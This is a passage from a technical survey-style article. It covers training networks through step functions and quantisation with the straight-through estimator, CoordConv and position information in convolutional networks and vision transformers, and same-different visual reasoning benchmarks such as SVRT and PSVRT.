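The slope u′ is zero everywhere except at the steps, where it doesn't exist. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients with the chain rule, therefore returns zero, so the weights never change.

The average error does depend on w, however. Suppose u has a single step, from 0 to 1 at zero. The model is wrong when w·x and v·x have opposite signs. For standard Gaussian inputs this happens with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between w and v, so the error falls steadily as w turns towards v. But a tiny change in w almost never changes the output on a given example, so the gradients on single examples average to zero even though the population gradient is not zero. With a random parity, by contrast, even the exact population gradient contains almost no information about the target.

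### Four ways around the staircase

One remedy is to replace each step with a sigmoid:

ũ(r) = z₀ + Σ (zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁) σ(c(r − zᵢ)), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

When c is large, the approximation follows the steps closely but is almost flat between them. With c = 100, for example, the slope at a step is 25 times the step's height, but a tenth of a unit away it is 0.0045 times the height. If the bias starts at a bad value, the inputs can fall on a wide flat stretch where training makes little progress.

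Another remedy is to leave out the staircase and train a plain network, with three hidden layers of 100 ReLU units, to predict y directly. This needs almost no knowledge of u, but the network must approximate sudden jumps with a continuous function, and gradient descent is slow to learn sharp features. A third remedy is to treat the problem as classification, using a network with one fewer hidden layer and 55 outputs, one per step, but this does not use the order of the steps.

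The forward-only rule keeps the staircase when computing the output but drops u′ from the update:

w ← w − η E[(u(w·x) − y) x].

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show the errors as plots and describe them in words, without giving figures.

| Method | Iterations plotted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed steps | 10,000 | Much slower training, which sometimes fails completely |
| Plain network | 10,000 | Reasonable fit, but inaccurate at the jumps |
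| One class per step | 10,000 | Blurred boundaries between classes |
| Forward-only rule | 5,000 | The most accurate, and the quickest to train and run |

The two larger networks are at a disadvantage in this comparison because they have to learn that the label depends on a single weighted sum. This is already built into both the smoothed version and the forward-only rule, so comparing those two is the better test of the update itself.

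### The convex loss behind the forward-only rule

Suppose u rounds down to whole numbers, the input is x = 2 and the hidden weight is 1.6. The label is 3, because 3.2 rounds down to 3. A model with w = 1.2 outputs 2, because 2.4 rounds down to 2. A small change in w would leave this output at 2, so the ordinary gradient is zero. The forward-only rule multiplies the error, −1, by the input and raises w by 2η. If repeated updates raise w to 1.5, the output becomes 3.

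The rule works in general because it is ordinary gradient descent on a different loss. Let U(r) be the area under the staircase from 0 to r, so that the slope of U is u, and define

M(w) = E[U(w·x) − y(w·x)].

Differentiating gives

∇M(w) = E[(u(w·x) − y) x],

which is exactly the forward-only update. Since u never decreases, the slope of U never decreases either, so U is convex. It remains convex as a function of w, because w·x is linear in w, and subtracting the linear term y(w·x) changes nothing. The gradient is zero at w = v, where every prediction is right, so v is a global minimum of M.

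*Omnipredicting Single-Index Models with Multi-Index Models* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2024) calls M the matching loss of u. If u(r) = r, M is the squared loss, apart from a constant and a factor of 2. If u is a sigmoid, M is the cross-entropy loss used in most classifiers. If u is a single step from 0 to 1, U(r) = max(0, r), and the update is the perceptron learning rule, which adds x to the weights when the model wrongly outputs 0 and subtracts x when it wrongly outputs 1.

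### What the convergence guarantee leaves out

Kakade, Kanade and colleagues (2011) proved in *Efficient Learning of Generalized Linear and Single Index Models with Isotonic Regression* that the forward-only rule works when u is known, never decreases and is L-Lipschitz, meaning its output changes at most L times as fast as its input. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a short proof that, if the weights also stay bounded, the squared error falls to ε within O(L²/ε²) steps.

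The proof tracks the distance from w to v. The update is related to the direction from v to w by

(w − v)·∇M(w) = E[(u(w·x) − u(v·x))(w·x − v·x)].

The two factors never have opposite signs, so this average is never negative. To turn it into a bound on the squared error, the proof uses the inequality

(u(a) − u(b))(a − b) ≥ (u(a) − u(b))²/L.

A staircase is not Lipschitz, so the guarantee doesn't cover the 55-step experiment. For a single step at zero, with a = 0.001 and b = −0.001, the left side of the inequality is 0.002 and the squared difference in outputs is 1, so L must be at least 500. The required L grows without limit as a and b get closer together on opposite sides of the step.

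A weaker guarantee still applies. M is convex, so by standard theory, training brings it within ε of its minimum in about 1/ε² training steps, with no condition on L. Hu and colleagues get the same number of training steps for a related method that also has to learn u. A low value of M doesn't by itself imply a low squared error, but it does when the inputs are Gaussian. The two outputs differ only if a step lies between w·x and v·x. If those two sums are close together, v·x must then be near a step, which is true of few inputs. It follows that the smallest squared error in the first T training steps is at most of order T^(−1/4). This is slower than the Lipschitz rate of T^(−1/2), but it shows that the experiment's success was not an accident.

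The labels may be noisy, as long as their average for each input x is u(w·x) for some w. Kakade and colleagues note that without such an assumption, the problem is at least as hard as learning parities with noise.

### The straight-through estimator

The same shortcut is now standard for training networks with rounded values. In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) consider units that output 0 or 1. Backpropagation can treat such a unit as if its output equalled its input and copy the gradient across, which they call the straight-through estimator. They note that the resulting gradient has the right sign for a single layer of units, but not necessarily after passing through more hidden layers.

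Its main use is quantisation, which stores a model's weights or activations with few bits to save memory and computation. A 4-bit weight, for instance, has at most 16 possible values. Quantisation-aware training rounds the weights during training so that the model can adapt. It keeps a full-precision copy w of every weight, runs the network with the rounded version r, and applies the gradient at r to w:

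w ← w − η∇F(r).

The full-precision copy lets small steps add up. If a weight is at 0.42 and each step adds 0.01, nine steps take it past 0.5, and its rounded value changes from 0 to 1. Rounding the stored weight after every step would erase this progress.

### Where the convex argument stops

Once rounded weights interact, the convex argument no longer applies. *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* (2026) gives an example with two weights and the loss

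½(q₁ − 0.7)² + ½(4q₁ − q₂ − 2)²

where q₁ and q₂ are w₁ and w₂ rounded to the nearest whole number. The paper uses it to show how a weight that flips back and forth across a rounding boundary makes the gradient of another weight noisy.

Training can also move away from the best solution. In the example, the best rounded weights are (1, 2), with a loss of 0.045. From there, the estimator still pushes w₁ down because q₁ is above 0.7. When w₁ falls below 0.5, q₁ flips to 0, and the next step pushes w₁ up and w₂ down. This repeats until w₂ also moves back and forth across a rounding boundary. With small steps, the pushes on each weight must cancel in the long run, so q₁ must average 0.7 and q₂ 0.8. Those averages would be the best weights without rounding, but the loss at the rounded weights then averages at least 1.3.

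No continuous loss has this update as its gradient. When w₂ crosses a boundary, the slope along w₁ jumps by 4 at every value of w₁, so the loss would also have to jump.

Positive results exist for shallow networks under restrictive conditions:

- *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (2019) analyses a network with two linear layers, binary activations and Gaussian inputs. If the substitute slope is well chosen, the expected update reduces the population loss. A poor choice makes training unstable near some minima, which the paper confirms on small photographs.
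- Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025), in *Beyond Discreteness*, add binary weights and a finite training set. For inputs with n dimensions, about n² examples are enough for the average of the weights over training to converge to the right answer, and about n⁴ for the weights themselves to reach it. With noisy labels, the weights repeatedly hit the exact answer and leave it again. In experiments, training fails on general non-Gaussian data, but normalising the data helps.
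- Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, shows that the estimator can again be exact descent on a convex loss. The hidden weights must start at zero, the output weights are fixed, and the network must be wide enough.

Under Ying's conditions, every hidden unit's weights remain a multiple of the same vector, so the network is only a linear classifier and could never learn XOR. The theorem gives good bounds on the error on new examples, but it doesn't explain how the estimator trains the useful hidden layers of a deep network.

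Theory also predicts slow training when there are few levels. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata, 2025) studies linear regression with rounded weights and inputs. The error plateaus and then drops sharply, and the plateau's length depends on the range the levels cover. With few bits, the error no longer falls steadily and convergence is slower.

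### Language models at four, three and two bits

Quantisation-aware training works well on large language models at moderate precision. *QUASAR* (Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a four-billion-parameter language model. The table gives average accuracy in percent on eight tests of reasoning, coding and long documents. The unrounded model scores 68.4.

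| Bits per weight | Simple rounding after training | GPTQ, a more careful rounding after training | Standard straight-through training | QUASAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62.0 | 65.7 | 65.2 | 66.1 |
| 3 | 13.0 | 54.1 | 55.0 | 59.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 20.5 | 34.8 |

At four bits, standard straight-through training does no better than careful rounding after training, which takes much less compute. At two bits, rounding after training destroys nearly all of the model's ability. Straight-through training recovers some of it, but the model still gets less than a third of its original score.

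Counathe and colleagues attribute the loss to computing the gradient at r but applying it to w. Under smoothness assumptions, they bound the average squared gradient during training by a sum of three terms. The first shrinks with more steps and the second with smaller steps. Neither change reduces the third, which is proportional to the rounding error, weighted by how much each weight affects the loss. An upper bound doesn't prove that training must stall, but the two-weight example shows that it can.

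QUASAR reduces the third term by choosing the levels at every step so that the most important weights have the smallest rounding errors. In one measurement, it added only 1.4% to the time per step. QUASAR still uses the straight-through estimator, so much of the damage at low precision comes from how the weights are rounded rather than from copying the gradient.

The choice of substitute slope may matter less for rounded weights than for rounded activations. *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* (2024) proves that, at small learning rates, many complex estimators for rounded weights behave almost like the plain straight-through estimator with a different learning rate. This doesn't contradict the 2019 result, which concerns rounded activations.

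Flat regions may also make training harder at low precision. *WinQ* (2026) reports that a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model converges much more slowly at one or two bits than at four, and links this to flatter curvature around the weights. *A Continuous Relaxation of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) proves that the flat stretches between rounding boundaries widen as precision falls, and proposes relaxing the number of bits during training to help the weights leave them. The straight-through estimator supplies a direction on such a stretch, but the full-precision weight still has to cross it before the model's output changes.

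## Why do convolutional networks struggle to turn coordinates into pixels?

A network's architecture can also make a simple task hard to learn, even when the loss is standard and every example is correctly labeled. *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution* (Liu, Lehman et al., 2018) demonstrates this with tasks that convert between a pixel's coordinates (x, y) and an image with only that pixel lit.

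### Three tasks on a small canvas

The canvas has 64 × 64 pixels. In the first task, the network receives (x, y) and must light that pixel, which amounts to choosing one of 4,096 classes. In the second, it receives an image with one lit pixel and must output that pixel's coordinates. In the third, it receives (x, y) and must paint a 9 × 9 square centred there. The square has to fit on the canvas, so its centre has 56 × 56 = 3,136 possible positions, which make up the whole dataset.

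Liu and colleagues divide the positions into training and test sets in two ways. The uniform split uses a random 80% of them for training, so almost every test position is next to training positions. The quadrant split uses three quarters of the canvas for training and the remaining quarter for testing, which makes it an out-of-distribution test.

| Task | Split | Best ordinary convolutional network | With coordinate channels |
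|---|---|---|---|
| Light a pixel | Uniform | 86% of test pixels right | 100% |
| Light a pixel | Quadrant | Almost none right | 100% |
| Read off coordinates | Uniform | Less than half a pixel of error | Accurate |
| Read off coordinates | Quadrant | About five pixels of error | Accurate |
| Paint a square | Uniform | Overlap of 0.83 | Perfect overlap |

In the first task, the ordinary network needed about 200,000 weights and more than an hour of training to reach 86% accuracy. The network with coordinate channels had about 7,500 weights and reached 100% in 10 to 20 seconds. Ordinary networks with up to 1.6 million weights did no better than 86%. Liu and colleagues also tried far more settings for the ordinary networks, so poor tuning did not cause the difference.

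The overlap in the last row is the area that the painted and correct squares share, divided by the total area they cover. A square that is one pixel off scores 0.80, so 0.83 is not much better. Finding the position is the difficult part, because a single 9 × 9 filter of ones turns a lit pixel into the square.

### Translation equivariance

Because a convolutional layer uses the same filter everywhere, shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount. This is translation equivariance, or

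f(shift(input)) = shift(f(input)).

Many papers loosely call equivariance "invariance", which strictly means that the output does not change at all when the input shifts. Equivariance is useful for recognising objects, which can appear anywhere in an image. But it also means that when a filter detects an ear, only the output's position in the grid shows where the ear is.

Suppose we copy the numbers x and y to every cell of a 64 × 64 grid and apply ordinary convolutions, ignoring the edges. Every cell has the same input, and a convolution applies the same weights at every cell, so the output is also the same everywhere. Every pixel therefore gets a probability of 1/4,096, whatever the weights are.

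CoordConv, the remedy that Liu and colleagues propose, adds two fixed channels to a layer's input. One contains each cell's row number and the other its column number, both scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A cell in column i and row j now receives x, y, i and j, and can compute the score

−(|x − i| + |y − j|).

Since |a| = max(0, a) + max(0, −a), computing the score takes four ReLU units and 20 weights. The score is zero at the correct pixel and negative everywhere else. It depends only on differences between coordinates, so it works equally well in a quadrant left out of training.

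The reverse task becomes similarly easy. If P is 1 at the lit pixel and 0 elsewhere, and i runs from 0 to 63, then max(0, i − 64(1 − P)) equals i at the lit pixel and 0 everywhere else. Summing this over the canvas gives x. Liu and colleagues' network for this task had only 900 weights.

In a layer with 3 × 3 filters and 64 channels in and out, the extra coordinate channels increase the number of weights only from 36,864 to 38,016. If training sets the weights on the coordinates to zero, the layer becomes an ordinary convolution again, so the network can learn how much to depend on position. Raw coordinates are enough for these tasks, although Fourier features work better when a network has to reproduce fine detail.

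### What the comparison does not separate

Equivariance does not fully explain the 86%, because the two networks in the first task differ in more than their coordinate channels. The CoordConv network works at full resolution with 1 × 1 filters. The ordinary network starts with a single cell containing x and y, then doubles the grid's height and width in each of six layers. The weights applied to a cell in the enlarged grid depend on its position, so this network can treat pixels differently.

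With 2 × 2 filters, which were among the best sizes, each layer splits every cell into four. Each binary digit of a pixel's column number then corresponds to a left or right choice at one layer. Columns 31 and 32 are neighbours, but in binary they are 011111 and 100000, so the network computes their scores with opposite halves of the filter in every layer. This may be why it generalised poorly even to adjacent pixels. It would also explain the failure on the quadrant split. The whole unseen quadrant comes from one of the four cells that the first layer produces. No pixel there is ever the right answer during training, so the network learns to give all of them low scores.

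The ordinary network therefore breaks equivariance, but in a way that doesn't help. Liu and colleagues note that its output changes irregularly from one position to the next. Testing coordinate channels in the enlarging network would show how much of the improvement comes from the coordinates alone.

Convolutional networks have similar trouble with the reverse task, turning pixels into coordinates. The ordinary network that did well on the uniform split failed completely on the quadrant split, and the one that had an error of five pixels on the quadrant split did poorly on the uniform split. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separately measure how much max-pooling (keeping only the largest value in each small window), batch normalisation and fully connected layers contributed.

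### Larger tests of CoordConv

Liu and colleagues then asked whether the same weakness holds back larger models. It does not seem to limit image classification. Adding a CoordConv layer to ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, raised its top-5 accuracy on the ImageNet photographs by 0.04 percentage points over five runs, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Top-1 accuracy fell by 0.01 points.

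Object detection depends more on position, since the network has to output the coordinates of a box around each object. On images of scattered handwritten digits, CoordConv raised the average overlap between proposed and true boxes by 24%, but only from 0.151 to 0.187. The overlap for the highest-scoring box rose from 0.50 to 0.64.

An ordinary image generator trained on pictures of one red and one blue shape placed them in only part of the available space. A CoordConv generator with 7% as many weights covered the space better, but the shapes' positions relative to each other varied slightly less.

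The last test was on nine Atari games. Liu and colleagues counted six games in which CoordConv improved a reinforcement learning agent's scores, two in which it made little difference and one in which it did slightly worse. Only two of the differences have p-values below 0.05. The average score rose from 16,250 to 35,300 in Asterix (p = 0.0003) and from 2,558 to 3,945 in Ms. Pacman (p = 0.0065). With nine independent comparisons, there is a 37% chance of getting, by luck, at least one p-value below 0.05, so the Asterix result is convincing and the Ms. Pacman result a little less so. CoordConv showed no immediate benefit with a second reinforcement learning method.

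### Position from the edges

One reason for the small gains may be that ordinary networks can already find out where they are. Convolutional networks usually surround each layer's input with zeros, so that the output keeps the same size. This zero padding breaks equivariance near the edges. Take a row of ones and a filter that adds three neighbouring values:

- after one layer: 2, 3, 3, 3, …, 3, 3, 2
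- after two layers: 5, 8, 9, 9, …, 9, 8, 5

Although the input is the same everywhere, the output differs at the edges, and this difference moves one cell further inwards with each layer. Layers that reduce the resolution make it spread faster, because each cell then covers more pixels.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for position information in networks trained to classify photographs. They froze the networks and trained one extra layer to output a map that rises steadily from left to right, whatever the image. The output's correlation with the correct map was 0.74 for VGG16, an older 16-layer network, and 0.93 for a 152-layer ResNet. The extra layer applied directly to the pixels scored 0.01. Removing the padding from VGG16 lowered its correlation to 0.38. They also trained VGG16 from scratch to label every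 pixel with the type of object it belongs to, and it scored 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, show that even a single convolutional layer followed by global max-pooling can tell whether an image patch is in the top left or the bottom right corner. For example, a filter that copies each value one cell to the left pushes a bright pixel at the left edge off the canvas but keeps one at the right edge, so the maximum over the output is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. In their experiments, an 18-layer ResNet could use such effects 128 pixels from the edge, and no pixel in a standard 224 × 224 input is more than 112 pixels from an edge.

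A network may use absolute position even when it is irrelevant to the task. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a small network to judge whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, the blocks were always near the top for one class and near the bottom for the other.

| Treatment of edges | Test images with the same bias | Test images with the bias reversed |
|---|---|---|
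| No padding | 100% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-around padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider zero padding (full convolution) | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Full convolution pads the input with enough zeros for every filter weight to reach every pixel, including those at the edges. It also raised ImageNet accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1% with only 50 training images per class.

In the table, the network without padding depends on position the most. A later paper, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), concludes that networks without padding cannot encode position. These results are compatible because the two experiments measure different things. On a blank image, a network without padding produces the same output everywhere, so the output contains no information about position. But when the image contains an object, fewer filter positions cover it near the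 edge than near the center, and a network can use this difference to locate the object.

Zero padding may also explain how Liu and colleagues' second network for the reverse task came within five pixels. The network ended by averaging over the whole canvas, so if it had been exactly equivariant, it would have given the same output wherever the lit pixel was. But its layers also skipped positions, which breaks equivariance too.

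### Sensitivity to small shifts

Most convolutional networks reduce the resolution of the image as they process it, for example by keeping every second value. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, illustrates the effect with the signal

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.

Taking the maximum of each successive pair in the repeating signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal first moves by one position, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. This is aliasing, in which fine detail turns into a false coarse pattern because the samples are too far apart. After several such layers, exact equivariance, meaning that the output shifts with the input, survives only for shifts by a multiple of the total reduction factor. For one network with a factor of 60 in each dimension, that is one in 3,600 possible shifts.

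Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured the consequences on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When they shrank a photograph and placed it on a black background, moving it by one pixel changed the network's answer in up to 30% of cases. With ordinary crops like those in training, the rate was mostly between 5% and 14%. Randomly shifting the training images did not solve the problem, because the networks learned to ignore shifts only in images that resembled the training set. Photographers tend to centre their subjects and shoot from similar distances, so the networks remained sensitive to shifts when objects were an unusual size.

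Zhang's remedy is to blur the values before discarding any. In the example, the two results become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which still differ but have the same average. With this change, ResNet-50 gave the same answer to two shifted copies of an image 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points more often, and its accuracy rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

Azulay and Weiss found that shifting a shrunken photograph still changed the answers of networks that use blurring about 15% of the time. Blurring cannot guarantee equivariance because the next activation function may create new fine detail. In their example, blurring and sampling a single bright point gives 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, depending on its position. The sums are equal, but a unit that responds to values above 5 detects the point only in the second case. A network that never reduced its resolution was perfectly invariant on small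 images, but keeping full resolution takes too much computation for large ones.

*Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) filters the activations as well, which removes the sensitivity to wrap-around shifts, where pixels that leave on one side return on the other. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested more realistic shifts, in which a new column of pixels enters the picture, as when a camera turns slightly. It compared each image's representation with those of 1,300 other images of the same class and checked whether a shift changed which one was most similar. For the alias-free network, some one-pixel shift changed the closest match for about 10% of images. For two large pretrained models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, it was about 40%.

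Labels are much more stable. A random one-pixel shift left DINOv2's label unchanged 97.6% of the time. Shifman and Weiss also propose choosing a crop by a fixed rule based on its contents, so that a shifted photograph usually yields the same crop. For DINOv2, this reduced the 40% to about 5% and lowered accuracy by one to two points.

### Position in vision transformers

Many vision models are transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine them by attention. Cutting a photograph into 16 × 16 patches is equivalent to a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time, so a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) removes the resulting aliasing and replaces standard attention with a shift-equivariant form. The share of answers that stayed the same after a wrap-around shift rose from 91.4% to 99.5%, while accuracy fell only slightly,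 from 82.0% to 81.8%. The new model was also more robust to realistic shifts than others of similar size, but it requires more computation.

Attention alone ignores the order of the patches, so a transformer needs some encoding of position. The original design adds a learned vector to each patch, one for each place in the grid. This is close to CoordConv, except that the network learns the coordinates instead of receiving them as numbers. Newer models such as DINOv3 often use rotary encoding. Attention compares a query vector q from one patch with a key vector k from another, and rotary encoding first rotates each by an angle proportional to its patch's row or column. For patches in columns m and n,

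(R(mθ)q) · (R(nθ)k) = q · R((n − m)θ)k

where R(a) is a rotation by the angle a and θ is a fixed frequency. The result depends only on the distance n − m, so rotary encoding is equivariant to shifts by whole patches, apart from effects at the edges.

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two encodings in trained models. With learned vectors, most of the spatial structure is contained in about 20 internal features, each active in a band of rows or columns. Scrambling these features between patches lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 points. Classification therefore depends on position in these models, although CoordConv barely affected classification in a ResNet. The models probably differ because a convolutional filter already has a fixed arrangement of neighbouring pixels, whereas a transformer needs the encoding to determine which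 patches are adjacent.

Models with rotary encoding appear to get absolute position from the edge of the image, as padded convolutional networks do. Mannes and colleagues could predict a patch's row or column from its representation after four layers with 95% to 100% accuracy at the border, but only 14% to 56% in the interior, where guessing would give 7%.

### Coordinates in recent systems

Researchers still use CoordConv where location matters. *Parameter conditioned interpretable U-Net surrogate model for data-driven predictions of convection-diffusion-reaction processes* (2026) adds coordinate channels to a convolutional network that predicts physical processes, because the effect of boundary conditions on the solution varies with location.

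The reverse task, turning pixels into coordinates, has also reappeared in software that operates a computer from screenshots. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, has to write a button's coordinates as digits. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025) attributes unreliable clicks to models having to learn implicitly how position encodings map to pixel numbers, and gives the model explicit coordinate markers to refer to. *How Auxiliary Reasoning Unleashes GUI Grounding in VLMs* (2025) reports that models can often locate an item internally but do much worse when they have to state its coordinates. In *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback*, Zhao and Chen (2025) train a model to move a visible cursor towards the target and correct its position after each step, instead of giving a single numerical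 answer.

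## Can vision networks learn whether two shapes are the same?

Convolutional networks also have trouble comparing one part of an image with another. The best-known test of this is the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 problems that Fleuret and colleagues published in 2011. Each problem has two classes of images showing simple closed curves, and the learner must find the rule that separates them. In problem 1, each image contains either two identical shapes or two different ones. In problem 9, each image contains three shapes, and the classes differ in whether the largest lies between the other two.

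Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, trained nine small networks on every problem. The networks had two, four or six convolutional layers and one of three filter sizes. Even the best network did worse on problems about sameness than on problems about spatial relations. Accuracy on two of the sameness problems, 7 and 20, stayed close to chance. In problem 20, one shape is the other's reflection across the line halfway between them. People in Fleuret's study worked out this rule from about six examples, but the best network had not learned it after a million.

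Ricci told Quanta Magazine (2021) that sameness made a good test because it is the simplest question about an image that doesn't depend on the image's features. Two blue triangles are the same as each other, and so are two red circles.

### The same images with two sets of labels

SVRT problems differ in their images as well as their rules, so the images could make some problems harder. To control for this, Ricci and colleagues designed PSVRT, in which each image contains two or more small squares filled with random bits. Every image has two labels. The spatial label records whether the squares are arranged more horizontally or vertically, and the other records whether at least two squares are identical.

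A network with four convolutional layers was trained on 20 million images per run, with ten runs for each setting. When the labels described the shapes' spatial arrangement, every run started learning immediately and soon approached 100% accuracy. When the labels indicated whether the shapes were the same, accuracy either jumped after a delay or stayed at chance. More than half of these runs stayed at chance when the images were over 60 pixels on a side.

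Doubling the number of filters or convolutional layers raised the accuracy of the successful runs but made success rarer. For XOR and the Game of Life, extra units made success more common, so a shortage of lucky starting weights is probably not the main problem here.

### Subtraction templates

Ricci and colleagues suggest that the networks that succeed learn subtraction templates, which are filters with positive weights in one region and matching negative weights in another. Suppose each item has four pixels, each 0 or 1. Weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the first item and −1, −2, −4 and −8 on the second give a total of zero only if the items are identical.

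The same template works for any pattern, so larger items should not make the task much harder. The experiment supports this. Going from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 items raises the number of possible patterns from 512 to about 560 trillion, but it made no significant difference to learning. A template works for only one displacement, however, meaning one distance and direction between the items. If the network cannot reuse it across the image, it needs a separate template for every pair of positions. For two 4 × 4 items that do not overlap, the numbers are:

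| Side of image | Displacements | Pairs of positions | Training images per pair of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pixels | 1,380 | 250,000 | 80 |
| 60 pixels | 6,360 | 5.2 million | 4 |
| 180 pixels | 62,280 | 490 million | 0.04 |

The number of displacements grows with the square of the image's side, and the number of pairs with its fourth power. This growth is not exponential, as Ricci and colleagues call it, but it still makes memorising every arrangement impractical. They infer the templates from the changes that made learning harder, not from the networks' weights, and the fit is imperfect. Accuracy also fell somewhat as the number of items rose from two to six, though they expected a negligible effect.

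### Why this is not a long parity

Because the items are random bits, the failure might seem to be another case of parity. A short calculation shows that it isn't. Let Aᵢ and Bᵢ be matching pixels in two items, written as +1 or −1, and let the label y be +1 for "same" and −1 for "different". Suppose that half of the images are "same" and that the items in the other half are independent. Then

E[y Aᵢ] = ½E[Aᵢ] − ½E[Aᵢ] = 0  
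E[y AᵢBᵢ] = ½ · 1 − ½ · 0 = ½.

A single pixel carries no information about the label, but comparing one pair of corresponding pixels from the two items predicts it with 75% accuracy. Comparing four pairs gives 97%, and ten pairs give 99.95%. With a parity of 30 bits, by contrast, knowing 29 of the bits does not help predict the answer. The useful signal here is always a product of two pixels, however large the items are, so the theorem on random parities does not explain the failure.

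The calculation assumes that the items stay in fixed places. When they can be anywhere in a 60 × 60 image, a template for one displacement applies to only about one image in 6,400 on average, so learning it hardly improves accuracy. The signal is spread over thousands of weak features, and random fluctuation may hide it, as in the line experiment. Learning the spatial label requires less precision, because moving an item by a few pixels rarely changes whether the arrangement is horizontal or vertical. One coarse filter therefore works for many displacements. This is only a rough argument, but it would explain why the same images are easy to classify with one set of labels and hard with the other.

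### Deeper networks and unfamiliar shapes

Ricci and colleagues proposed that recognising sameness may require feedback, such as attention or the grouping of features into objects. *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components* confirmed that convolutional networks handle spatial relations more easily than sameness. It also found that people's brain signals differed between the two kinds of task, and interpreted the differences as a sign of attention and working memory.

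Even if people use feedback for this task, networks may not need it. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested ResNet-50, a network without feedback, that had been pretrained on ImageNet photographs. With 28,000 training images, it reached high accuracy on all 23 SVRT problems. With only 1,000, it still did worse on sameness problems than on spatial-relation problems.

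Funke and colleagues also object to comparing people's six examples with a network's million, because people bring a lifetime of visual experience to the test. This is a fair point, but Ricci and colleagues cite an experiment in which newborn ducklings, with almost no visual experience, learned the concept of sameness from a single example. Evolution may have given the ducklings a head start.

High accuracy on SVRT does not show that a network has learned a general rule, because the test images come from the same generator as the training images. In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) trained ResNets on problem 1 and tested them on nine new kinds of image with the same rule. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a random "same" image gets a higher score than a random "different" one, and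 is 0.5 at chance.

The pretrained ResNet-50 scored above 0.9 on new images of the original kind and above 0.8 on outlined polygons that resembled them. But its score fell to 0.7 or less when the outlines had random colours or the shapes were filled in, and on two sets called lines and arrows. Training on every kind except the one tested improved its scores on most kinds, but the lines set remained difficult.

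After training on all ten kinds, the networks still did poorly on three of four new sets. Most of their errors were judging "different" pairs to be the same. They had no trouble telling whether the lower object was to the left or right of the upper one, even in the new sets, so they could evidently locate the objects.

In a Nautilus article, Puebla called it "very unlikely" that convolutional networks would solve the problem by themselves, while Funke advised against general claims about what such networks cannot learn.

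### Pretraining and the choice of shapes

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) compared networks trained from scratch with networks pretrained on ImageNet or by CLIP. CLIP, which trains a network to match images with their captions, used 400 million images. They then tuned each network on pairs of one of four kinds of object: squiggles like those in SVRT, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, or photographs of objects. Each kind had 6,400 training images, and the test objects were always new.

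When trained from scratch on squiggles, ResNet-50 scored 49.8% and a vision transformer scored 51.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Their training loss fell to zero, so they had fitted the training images, unlike the stuck networks in PSVRT, but they had learned nothing that worked on new shapes. ImageNet pretraining raised the two scores to 84.8% and 95.4%, and CLIP pretraining raised them to 97.7% and 99.6%.

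After learning the task on squiggles, the CLIP-pretrained transformer could also do it with other kinds of object, with an average accuracy of 97.8%. The table gives its median accuracy in percent.

| Tuned on | Tested on squiggles | Characters | Shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
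| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

The transfer mostly works in one direction because a network trained on photographs or coloured shapes can judge sameness by colour or texture, which squiggles do not have. A transformer trained from scratch on coloured shapes answered "same" for 86% of the pairs that matched only in colour. The CLIP-pretrained transformer did so for only 12%, but it answered "same" for 89% of the pairs that matched in colour and texture but not shape. When it was trained on plain grey shapes instead, that 89% fell to 2%.

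Tuning on squares of random noise usually transferred badly too. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the networks compared only a small region of each square. That would be enough for noise, since ten pairs of pixels already give almost perfect accuracy, as the calculation for random bits shows. But ten pairs of pixels from two different squiggles could easily match by chance. Squiggles may therefore be good training material because they leave few shortcuts.

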